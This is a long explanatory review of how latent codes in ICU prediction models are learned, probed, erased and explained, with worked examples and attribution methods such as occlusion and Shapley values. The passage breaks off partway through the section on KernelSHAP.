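# Latent representations in clinical deep learning and explainable AI in critical care

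## Predictive models in intensive care and the codes inside them

Deep learning models can use an intensive care patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to die, go into shock or need a ventilator. To do this, a model compresses thousands of measurements into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, latent representation or embedding. Training determines what the numbers represent, and nobody assigns them a clinical meaning. Explainable AI is a set of methods for explaining how a model arrived at its output, and for these models the explanation has to deal with the latent code.

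People ask for such explanations most in critical care. Drudi, Matta and colleagues, in *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, describe doctors there making high-stakes decisions quickly, with more data than they can absorb. A doctor with minutes to act on a score cannot wait to see whether it proves right, so the reasons behind it are one of the few things the doctor can check.

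### The data and the tasks

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients who have, or may soon develop, life-threatening organ failure. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) lists several kinds of data in ICU records: demographics, bedside vital signs such as heart rate, the settings of machines such as ventilators, manual observations such as urine output, laboratory values, and treatments. Lactate, the most important laboratory value in this section, tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. The treatments include vasopressors, which are drugs that maintain blood pressure.

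These data arrive at very different rates. In the Swiss records that Yèche and colleagues used, monitors log most vital signs every two minutes, while laboratory results arrive every couple of hours at most. A table with one row per time step is therefore mostly empty. The gaps are not random, because doctors often order a lactate test when something looks wrong. Yèche and colleagues used this pattern by including measurement density, the share of time points at which a variable has a value, among their models' hand-crafted features.

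Some tasks require one prediction per stay, such as whether the patient will die, given data from the first 24 hours. Others require predictions throughout the stay. In the Swiss benchmark, a model predicts every five minutes whether circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours. Circulatory failure is defined as a lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or any drug that acts on the blood vessels. Respiratory failure is defined similarly, by how much oxygen reaches the blood relative to the amount breathed in. Researchers also predict sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection) and the need for intubation, usually defined as the start of mechanical ventilation. These events are often rare. In the Swiss data, circulatory failure follows within 12 hours at only about 4% of the eligible time points.

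Three public datasets carry most of this research:

- MIMIC-IV, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe, comes from one Boston hospital and covers 94,458 ICU stays by the count in *M3*, an article on a tool for querying it.
- eICU, from Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, holds over 200,000 admissions to units across the United States.
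- HiRID comes from the University Hospital in Bern and has unusually fine time resolution; its second version, which Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *RMS*, prepared, holds 55,858 admissions.

### One patient's 48 hours

An invented patient, a 67-year-old woman with pneumonia, arrives with a heart rate of 112 and a mean arterial pressure of 71 mmHg. Two hours later her lactate is 2.4 mmol/l. At hour 20 her pressure drops to 62, which meets the definition of circulatory failure, and the team starts noradrenaline, a vasopressor. By hour 24 her pressure has risen to 74. Over the 48 hours the monitor logs 1,440 heart rates and the laboratory returns six lactates. Nobody orders troponin I, a blood marker of heart damage.

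The model in this example is a simplified version of one that Lyu, Hüser and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Clinical Predictions through Unsupervised Time Series Representation Learning*, tested at ETH Zurich. (They compressed 12 hours at a time; the example takes all 48 at once.)

First, software lays the record out on an hourly grid. With 94 variables and 48 hours, the grid has 4,512 cells.

Lyu and colleagues then filled the gaps by carrying each laboratory value forward for up to a day. After that they used the average of the patient's own earlier values, or the population median if she had none. So the lactate of 2.4 is repeated every hour until the next blood test, and the troponin column holds 48 values that nobody measured. Their 94 variables also leave out infusions, so the input includes the fall and recovery in blood pressure but not the drug that raised it.

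The software then scales each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that heart rate and sodium have comparable ranges.

The encoder, which produces the code, is a recurrent neural network. It processes the 94 values for each hour in turn, updating an internal state as it goes. Its state after hour 48 is the latent code z, a list of 94 numbers such as 0.42, −1.37 and 0.08. Everything the model will use about this woman has to pass through this narrow layer, called the bottleneck.

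The last step turns the code into a risk:

risk = σ(w · z + b)

Here w is a list of 94 weights, one for each number in the code, and b is a constant. Training on past patients with known outcomes sets both. The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a) maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum for this patient is −0.8, her predicted risk of dying in hospital is 31%. Anyone can check that arithmetic, and could even find that the code's second number contributed most to the sum, but this would not explain what that number represents.

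Newer models don't use the grid. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) feed in each event separately, with its name, value, unit and time, so a test that nobody ordered has no entry. Their encoder is a transformer, a network that relates the events in a sequence to one another, and a pooling step merges the results into one code per stay. Eighteen separate output layers use this code to predict targets that include death, shock within 8 hours and ventilation within 12. Preparation still alters the data, because Jang and colleagues discard as implausible every measurement below the 1st or above the 99th percentile for its variable. This rule will probably also remove some true readings from the sickest patients.

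### Training an encoder without outcomes

One way to train an encoder is to adjust it, together with the final weights, until the risk scores fit what happened to past patients. That takes labels. An autoencoder needs none. It pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the original measurements from the code alone, and training reduces the reconstruction loss:

L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

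In this formula, xₜ is the list of measurements at hour t, x̂ₜ is the decoder's reconstruction of it, and T is the number of hours. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on all variables at each hour, averaged over the T hours. Since the code is much smaller than the input, the decoder cannot rebuild everything, and training favours whatever reduces the total error most. The formula does not take death or shock into account, so a rare, deadly pattern that adds little to the squared error can drop out of the code.

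The simplest autoencoder flattens the whole time window into one long list, so its structure does not account for order. The sequence-to-sequence version keeps the same loss but uses recurrent networks for both the encoder and the decoder, as in the example above. Lyu and colleagues also built a forecasting version, whose decoder predicts the next 12 hours instead of reconstructing the past 12. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a range of likely values for each number in the code, and the loss gains a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as those ranges depart from a distribution fixed in advance. *Representation Learning with Autoencoders for Electronic Health Records* (2019) describes this term as imposing a prior on the latent layer. In practice, the term keeps the codes from scattering but makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

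"Self-supervised" describes any training in which the targets come from the data themselves, which strictly includes autoencoders. In current work it usually means something closer to filling in blanks. Jang and colleagues hide 30% of the events of each type and train the model to identify them. They also hide 5% of the remaining values of eleven important variables, such as heart rate and sodium, and train the model to estimate them. Targets vary between models. In *PhysioJEPA*, Fox, Hoang and colleagues (2026) learn codes from 30-minute segments of raw bedside signals.

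A model's target affects which tasks its codes are good for. When Lyu and colleagues used each set of codes to rebuild the past 12 hours, codes from the plain autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.040. For predicting the next 12 hours, codes from a forecasting model did best, with an error of 0.098 compared with 0.114 for the autoencoder.

### Why anyone wants the compression

The original argument for learned representations was that labelled records are scarce. Hospitals have vast numbers of records, but an expert often has to identify which patients had the condition of interest, and experts have little time. An encoder can learn from all the records, labelled or not, and a small classifier then needs only a few labelled ones.

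Lyu and colleagues tested this on 20,878 eICU patients, predicting death or discharge within 24 hours. With labels for just 75 patients, classifiers that used the codes outperformed networks trained directly on the measurements. With all the labels, the best codes and the raw measurements tied for death, with an AUROC of 0.89. This is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random one who survived, and guessing gives 0.5. For discharge, the raw measurements were slightly ahead, 0.834 to 0.825, although the codes did better on both tasks by a measure that gives more weight to the rare positive cases. In the appendix, a code of only two numbers still reached an AUROC of 0.84 for death. In an MIT thesis from the same year, *Generalizable neural network representations of patient state in the intensive care unit*, Gong (2018) likewise found that learned codes predicted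 death and the start of ventilation or vasopressors about as well as the raw features did.

So compression had little effect on accuracy, and for a while simpler methods did better. In 2021 Yèche and colleagues found that boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, beat deep networks on most of the Swiss tasks. In 2025 Hüser and colleagues still chose boosted trees for their system, which predicts respiratory failure from 15 variables.

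The stronger case for codes today is that one encoder can be reused across many tasks and hospitals. Jang and colleagues trained a model in Boston that averaged an AUROC of only about 0.65 when applied unchanged to outside datasets. With 1% of the local labels from Bern, its AUROC there rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. Jagd, DeVries and Winther, in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, also found that pretraining on pooled records helped most when labelled data were scarce.

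*LLM4EHR* (Li, Capstick and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in ICU prediction from purpose-built models to foundation models, which learn general codes from large mixed datasets before anyone picks a task. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025) presents ICareFM, which was trained on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. It outperforms conventional machine learning models and can make predictions for hospitals and tasks absent from its training. Outside intensive care, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) presents the Comet models, which were trained on the records of 118 million patients to predict the next medical event, and *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that combines three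 decades of hospital records of many kinds into a single representation per patient.

The usual explanation for why so few numbers should be enough is that medicine measures many things, but far fewer underlying processes drive them. Patel (2025) gives this explanation in *The Latent Space Hypothesis*, a perspective article with no experiment of its own. For example, a failing circulation changes blood pressure, lactate and urine output together, so a model does not need a separate number for each. Patel concedes that acute events such as trauma follow different rules from slow disease, which is a problem for applying this explanation to intensive care.

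### Interpretable, explained, faithful, plausible

People use "explainable" for several different properties, and much of the disagreement about clinical AI comes from mixing them up.

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its whole computation, so it needs no separate explanation. One example is a bedside score that adds up points for a few measurements. The 48-hour model above is not interpretable, even though its last step is a simple weighted sum.

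A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained model reached a prediction, without changing the model. In intensive care, it is usually an attribution, which scores how much each variable at each time point contributed to the prediction. Producing an explanation does not establish that it is correct.

A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed. Testing this requires experiments on the model but doesn't require a clinician. A plausible explanation looks right to a clinician but can describe the model wrongly.

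Suppose the attribution method links the invented patient's 31% risk to her high lactate. Any intensive care doctor would find that explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network actually relied on how often her team tested lactate. Testing frequency leaves a trace even in the filled grid, because the value changes more often when it is measured more often. A faithful explanation would identify the testing frequency. It would look odd but be far more useful, because a hospital with different testing habits would get different scores for equally sick patients.

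Real models do learn hospital habits. Hüser and colleagues found that adding drug variables to their respiratory failure model improved it only slightly in Bern and made it transfer poorly to Amsterdam. They traced the poor transfer to differences in how the two hospitals use loop diuretics, heparin and propofol. For their main model, which leaves out the drug variables, they computed attributions with SHAP, a widely used method, and judged the relationships between the variables and the risk physiologically plausible. This check is useful because an absurd relationship would have pointed to a fault, but testing whether the attributions are faithful requires comparing them with the model rather than with physiology.

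## Why the numbers in a latent code are hard to audit

An audit of a latent code has to establish what its numbers represent and whether the model's predictions depend on them. The weights in the last layer of the 48-hour model show how much each number adds to the risk score, but those contributions depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

### One prediction, many possible codes

Suppose a code has only two numbers, (2, 0), and the last layer multiplies them by the weights (1, 0). The score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, and all of it comes from the first number. Now add a step at the end of the encoder that rotates every code by 45 degrees, and rotate the weights by the same angle. The code becomes (1.41, 1.41) and the weights become (0.71, 0.71). The score is still 2, but each number now contributes 1. Other angles split the score differently:

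| Rotation | Code | Weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | (0.87, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 45° | (1.41, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 90° | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 and 2 | 2 |

Applying the same rotation R to the latent code z and the weights w leaves every patient's score unchanged, because (Rw) · (Rz) = w · z. An auditor would credit the first number in the code before the rotation and the second after a 90° rotation, although the two models give identical predictions. Training on outcomes can't distinguish the two models, because the outcomes constrain only the scores.

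An autoencoder has the same problem. Rotating its code doesn't change the reconstruction loss if the decoder first rotates the code back, because it then rebuilds exactly the same measurements. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) illustrates this with an ideal code for photographs of faces, whose three numbers stand for the angle of the face, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first number is 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. The code holds as much information as before, but nobody could name what any of its numbers stands for.

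Only the code is ambiguous. The predicted risk for a given set of measurements is the same at every angle, so a method that depends only on how the output changes with the input will give the 2.4 lactate the same importance in all four models. That is a good reason to explain predictions in terms of measurements, but such explanations don't show what else the code contains.

### The impossibility theorem

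Researchers call a code disentangled if a change in one underlying factor changes only one number in the code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no training method can guarantee such a code from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the model and the data.

The theorem concerns two or more independent factors, z, that generate the data. It establishes that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

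- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z.
- Every number in f(z) depends on every number in z (in symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j).

Suppose one process turns z into data, and a second starts from f(z), undoes f and then continues as the first does. Both produce the same data with the same probabilities, so a training method that uses only the data returns the same code for both. If that code separates the factors in z, it must mix the factors in f(z), so it is wrong for at least one of the two processes.

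When the factors have bell-shaped distributions, f can be a simple rotation. A rotation would be detectable for some other distributions, such as uniform ones, but the theorem covers those too, using more complicated functions. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more records doesn't help.

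In a clinical example, the two factors might be the severity of shock and the severity of lung failure. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives their sum and their difference, apart from a constant factor. A doctor could reasonably call these "how ill the patient is" and "whether the trouble is more in the circulation or the lungs". Both pairs of factors make sense, and under the theorem's assumptions there is no way to choose between them from the records alone.

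### Ways of fixing the axes

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method could exploit. One way to exploit this structure is to use a second observed variable. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) showed that a variational autoencoder cannot recover its factors if the prior, the distribution set in advance for the code, is the same for every record. If the prior instead depends on an observed variable, such as a class label, the time or earlier measurements, the model can often recover the factors except for their order and scale.

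Suppose two independent factors each have a variance of 1 in the first hour of a stay, and by hour 40 the variance of the first has grown to 4. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the two rotated numbers are uncorrelated in the first hour, so the rotation can't be detected. By hour 40, they have a correlation of 0.6. Requiring the numbers to be independent at every hour would therefore rule out the rotated version. This works only if the variance changes, since a change in the averages alone could leave the rotation undetected.

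The result requires the factors to be independent once the hour, or whatever else the prior depends on, is known. That is a strong assumption in intensive care, where a failing circulation can damage the kidneys and the two often worsen together. Even when the assumption holds, the method doesn't label the factors it recovers, so someone still has to work out what each one is.

A standard variational autoencoder also has preferred axes, though its designers probably didn't intend this. Its encoder adds noise to each number in the code independently (a diagonal posterior). Rotating the code would generally make the noise correlated across numbers, which such an encoder cannot represent. Rolínek and colleagues showed that training therefore favours a decoder in which small changes to different numbers alter the reconstruction in perpendicular directions, much as in principal component analysis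 (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) describes the simplest case, a linear model, where the diagonal posterior fixes the axes except for their order and sign.

So the rotation argument is weaker for these models, but it still applies to the plain autoencoder in the 48-hour example, which adds no noise. The preferred axes reflect how the measurements vary together, which may not match any distinction that doctors make.

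Experiments have tested how far preferred axes help in practice, though on toy images of things like simple shapes and cars. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders with diagonal posteriors, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, and scored how well each code separated the known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. They found no reliable way to pick out the good codes without labels. Settings chosen on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time when applied to randomly chosen others.

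Patel is less concerned and calls the existence of many valid codes "a feature, not a bug". Two hospitals might organise their codes differently, one by anatomy and the other by disease mechanism, and both could describe patients accurately. This seems right for prediction. But an auditor who has worked out what the seventeenth number represents at one hospital has learned nothing about the seventeenth number at the other. The same is true if one hospital retrains its model from a new seed.

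### What goes into a code and what drops out

Fixing the axes would not ensure that each number stands for one clinical fact. A code has to represent many facts with few numbers, and training does not require each fact to have its own number. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on X-rays and their written reports. They averaged the codes of different patient groups, such as men and women, and compared the averages number by number. The differences were small and spread across many numbers, so deleting one or two would not remove information about a patient's sex from the code.

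If the model has a decoder, an auditor can also test how the numbers depend on one another. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) replace one number with a random value, decode the altered code into data and encode the result again. If the number keeps its new value, the decoder uses it. If it returns close to its original value, the decoder ignores it. If other numbers change too, the auditor has to interpret the group together. Leeb and colleagues also warn that a number can correlate with a real factor without affecting that factor in the decoder's output, so an auditor who relies on correlation alone could label a number with a factor it doesn't affect.

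Other information never reaches the code. In *From Compression to Precision*, Botvidsson, Corino and Mainardi measured this loss for the pulse signal from a finger oximeter, the clip that also estimates blood oxygen. They trained autoencoders on 30-second segments from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, and varied the width of the bottleneck from 8 to 72 numbers. The average squared error fell from 0.0415 with 8 numbers to 0.0117 with 72, with diminishing improvement beyond 48. The error also varied more between patients when the code was narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.0102 for 8 numbers compared with 0.0019 for the widest code.

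Even the best model reconstructed segments with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, significantly less accurately than segments with occasional early beats. An average error would hide this difference. It isn't clear that the model lost anything a doctor needs, though. A code could preserve the irregular timing of the beats but get the shape of each pulse slightly wrong, and squared error doesn't separate timing errors from shape errors.

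Latent codes also reflect the care that staff gave. In the 48-hour example, an encoder could learn to represent the recovery in blood pressure as a sign of treatment, even if its input doesn't include the drug. Imaging offers clearer evidence. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) decomposed the codes of patients who had abdominal CT scans and found that they contained information about tubes, drains and traces of surgery, which they say could confound predictions made from the whole code.

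A model can look better than it is when its latent code captures signs of treatment. Sourget and colleagues tested six models on pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, and five of the six models did better when the patients with pneumothorax had drains. But a patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already, so detecting the condition is less useful in those cases.

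### Probing a code

The standard way to find out whether a code contains some property is to train a probe. The auditor freezes the encoder, computes codes for patients whose property is known, and fits a small classifier to predict the property from the code. If the property is sex, a linear probe has the form

p(female) = σ(v · z + c)

where fitting chooses the weights v and the constant c. The auditor then measures the AUROC on patients the probe has not seen. The closer it is to 1, the easier the property is to read off.

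Probes have a big advantage here because rotating the code doesn't change their predictions. Fitting can choose any direction in the code, so v rotates with it. A probe can therefore detect a property spread over many numbers without anyone interpreting them individually. Probes also detect properties that plots miss. Sourget and colleagues used PCA to plot the codes in two dimensions and coloured them by sex, race and age. No clear pattern appeared, although probes could recover all three properties from at least some of the models.

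The drawback is that the answer depends on the probe. For a model called MedCLIP, Sourget and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.59 when predicting sex with a linear probe and 0.94 with a small neural network. A linear probe's failure does not show that the property is absent, and a powerful probe that succeeds may have learned much of the task itself. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) makes the same point about probe capacity for codes from language models, citing Hewitt and Liang (2019).

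Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to deal with powerful probes. Working on language, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only get the labels right by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. High accuracy with low selectivity is weak evidence about what the code contains.

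In a hospital version, each patient would get one random label for all of their records. If a probe learned these labels and then predicted them correctly on other records from the same patients, it would be identifying individual patients. An auditor should therefore put all of a patient's records in either the fitting set or the test set, as Sourget and colleagues did.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than its intended target. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The experiments suggest that the models predicted race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

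### What probes have recovered

Most of the evidence comes from images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that deep learning models could classify a patient's race even from heavily corrupted images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe on CheXzero, a chest X-ray model trained without demographic labels, reached an AUROC of 0.92 for female sex, 0.94 for an age of 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black race. Three experienced radiologists who judged the same 480 X-rays did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A radiologist reviewing the model's inputs would therefore have had no way to tell that they contained information about race.

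The finding extends beyond X-rays. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the last layers of models for chest, eye and skin disease all contain significant demographic information.

A code can even identify the person who was scanned. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) took the code of one brain scan and searched the rest of the dataset for the most similar code. With the most revealing encoder, the closest match came from the same person up to 99% of the time in one dataset and more than 90% of the time in another. None of the encoders had been trained to identify people. The datasets had only 69 and 150 people, and matching would presumably be harder among a large hospital's patients.

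Recognising a patient from a latent code is different from telling whether the patient's record was used for training. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that how strongly a chest X-ray code encoded a patient's sex, race or age mostly did not predict whether an attacker could tell that the record was in the training data. The size of the classifier on top of the code and how long it was trained mattered far more.

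The closest equivalents in intensive care concern text. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that recovered the patient's sex from codes of MIMIC-III clinical notes in 88% of cases, diseases in 70% and symptoms in 82%. It is not very surprising that a code for a note contains what the note says. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) is more informative, although it tested the notes themselves rather than a code made for another purpose. Models could predict patients' self-reported race from nursing notes even after explicit mentions of it were removed. Words for bruising, redness and paleness strongly predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses notice or record these signs less often on darker skin.

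Comparable probes of codes from bedside measurements are hard to find. Age and sex would be poor targets because many of these models receive both as inputs. Probing for the hospital, the drugs given or the number of blood tests ordered would be more useful, since Hüser and colleagues found that differences in drug use between hospitals can stop a model from transferring.

### Present but unused

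A probe shows that a property is in the code, but the model may not be using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, considered it unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. The usual approach is erasure, in which an auditor removes the property from the code and checks whether the predictions change. Language researchers call this amnesic probing.

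A latent code can contain a patient's sex even if the risk model doesn't use it. For example, four patients might have the codes (2, 1), (2, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the first number is 2 for severe illness and 0 for mild illness, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. A probe with weights (0, 1) identifies the sex of all four correctly. If the risk model has weights (1, 0), its scores are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Setting the second number to 0 for everyone stops the probe from identifying sex but leaves the scores unchanged. If the risk model's weights were (1, 0.5), the scores would be 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and setting the second number to 0 would change all of them.

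In real codes, the property is rarely confined to one number, so the auditor needs a general way to remove it. A common choice is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its formula, which in the notation used here is

r(z) = z − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average code and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. Read from right to left, the formula first centres the code and rescales it so that all directions have equal variance. P then picks out the direction associated with the property, and Σ^½ restores the original scale before the subtraction. For a yes-or-no property, this removes a single direction. Afterwards, the average code is the same for both groups, and no linear probe can predict the property better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the eraser. Among linear methods that achieve this,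 LEACE changes the codes the least, measured by squared distance.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, carried out a large study of this kind on 230,697 chest X-rays from Boston, many of them from intensive care and emergency patients. They used a related linear method to remove each of 24 patient characteristics from the codes of six models. They then retrained a classifier for each of ten X-ray findings and measured how much AUROC it lost:

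| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

An audit that ranked characteristics only by how well a probe could read them would have made sex the top concern, although sex made almost no difference. Heart failure made the most difference but was harder to read. The best predictor of the loss was how strongly the characteristic and the finding were associated in the patients, which explained about half of the variation.

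Because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, their test measures whether the task needs the information. A classifier already in use could depend on sex and still learn to do without it if retrained. To audit a deployed model, it would be better to keep its weights fixed, as in the four-patient example. Erasing a random direction for comparison also helps, because any removal can do some damage.

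Linear removal leaves much of the information about a property in the latent code. After Kim and colleagues applied their procedure, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Askari and Golnari found something similar when they applied LEACE to a chest X-ray model called RAD-DINO. A linear probe's score for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a neural network's score fell only from 0.998 to 0.994. A model with a nonlinear last stage might keep using the property after such an erasure, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had never mattered. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a nonlinear removal method for five characteristics, the order of importance stayed the same.

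### When the property goes together with the illness

A bigger difficulty arises when the property and the illness are correlated. Suppose there are now eight patients, coded as before. Three of the four women are severely ill, but only one of the four men is. The risk model still has weights (1, 0), so it ignores sex. LEACE has to give women and men the same average code, and to do that it must change the first number as well. The formula works out as follows:

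| Patients | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill women | 2 | 1.5 |
| Severely ill men | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mildly ill women | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mildly ill men | 0 | 0.5 |

All the scores have changed, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model used sex. Among severely ill patients, the first number used to be the same for both sexes, but the erasure has made it differ by sex.

He and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. If the property and the task are correlated, no version of the code can equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping any linear signal for the task. They demonstrated this on hospital X-rays in which nearly nine out of ten patients with a chest tube also had a pneumothorax. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could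 still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. When they equalised the averages within each diagnosis instead, the classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect.

An audit is easy to pass if the auditor reuses the data that LEACE was fitted to. A linear probe fitted and tested on that data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the result is no evidence about new patients.

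Results so far are mixed on whether erasure makes a model fairer. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, and the differences in AUROC between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow. Askari and Golnari removed sex, race and age and measured how often a model classified sick patients as healthy. This rate was higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, but after erasure the gap fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with one encoder and from 0.136 to 0.101 with another. The two findings are probably compatible, because AUROC within a group depends only on how the model ranks the patients in that group, whereas the rate of missed illness also depends on whether the group's scores are too low overall.

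For the 48-hour model, the property most worth testing is how often the team measured lactate. A probe could show whether the code contains this frequency, and erasing it while keeping the model's weights fixed could show whether the predicted risk depends on it. But doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so erasing the number of tests across all patients would also remove some information about severity. Comparing patients who are about equally ill would work better, but the auditor would still have to decide which measurements define "equally ill".

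## How attribution methods score vital signs, laboratory values and time points

Latent codes are difficult to read, so attribution methods score the measurements that go into them. These methods treat the encoder and the last layer as one function, f, which turns a patient's record into a risk, and calculate how much each measurement contributed to that risk. For the 48-hour model, this produces 4,512 scores, one for each cell of the hourly grid.

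The methods differ in how they define a contribution, which is easiest to see with only two inputs. Let a be 1 if the patient has low blood pressure and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if she has high lactate and 0 otherwise. An invented model computes

risk = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.2ab

In this example, a patient's risk is 0.1 with neither low blood pressure nor high lactate, 0.4 with low pressure alone, 0.3 with high lactate alone and 0.8 with both. The baseline, the input that stands for absence, is a patient with neither finding. For a patient with both, an attribution has to explain the rise of 0.7 above the baseline risk. Low pressure alone adds 0.3 and high lactate alone adds 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 arises only when both are present.

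### Occlusion

The simplest method replaces one input with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in risk:

score of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i replaced)

Occlusion scores a finding by how much the predicted risk falls when that finding is removed. Suppose low blood pressure and high lactate together raise a patient's predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.8. Removing the low pressure lowers the risk to 0.3, and removing the high lactate lowers it to 0.4, so the findings score 0.5 and 0.4. These scores add up to 0.9, although the risk rose by only 0.7. The extra 0.2 arises because the model adds 0.2 to the risk only when both findings are present, and occlusion counts that amount in both scores.

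Occlusion can also miss an effect entirely. For example, a model might add 0.3 to the risk if any lactate value in the last 12 hours was high. A single blood test, carried forward, fills all 12 hourly cells with the same high value. Replacing any one cell leaves 11 high values, so the risk doesn't change and every cell scores zero.

Replacing several consecutive hours at once would solve this, but the user has to choose how many. Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 methods to the Swiss circulatory failure task in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* and noted that nobody knows how long a stretch of measurements leads up to the failure. Replacing one cell at a time is also slow. It takes 4,512 runs of the 48-hour model, and would take 465,696 for a week of Swiss data, which has 231 variables at 2,016 time points.

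### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In attribution, they divide the rise in risk from a baseline among the inputs. The method adds the inputs to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect across those orders.

In the example, low pressure and lactate can be added in either order. If low pressure comes first, it adds 0.3 and lactate then adds 0.4. If lactate comes first, it adds 0.2 and low pressure then adds 0.5. The averages are 0.4 for low pressure and 0.3 for lactate, which sum to 0.7. In the model with 12 copies of one lactate value, each copy would get a twelfth of lactate's 0.3.

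The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, and the sum covers every subset S that leaves out input i. The term f(S) is the risk when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that Shapley values are the only way to split a prediction into a sum of input scores that has three properties. The scores and the baseline risk add up to the prediction, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution.

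The exact calculation is out of reach for a real record, because the number of subsets doubles with every input. For 4,512 cells, it has 1,359 digits. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results. It gives each subset the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

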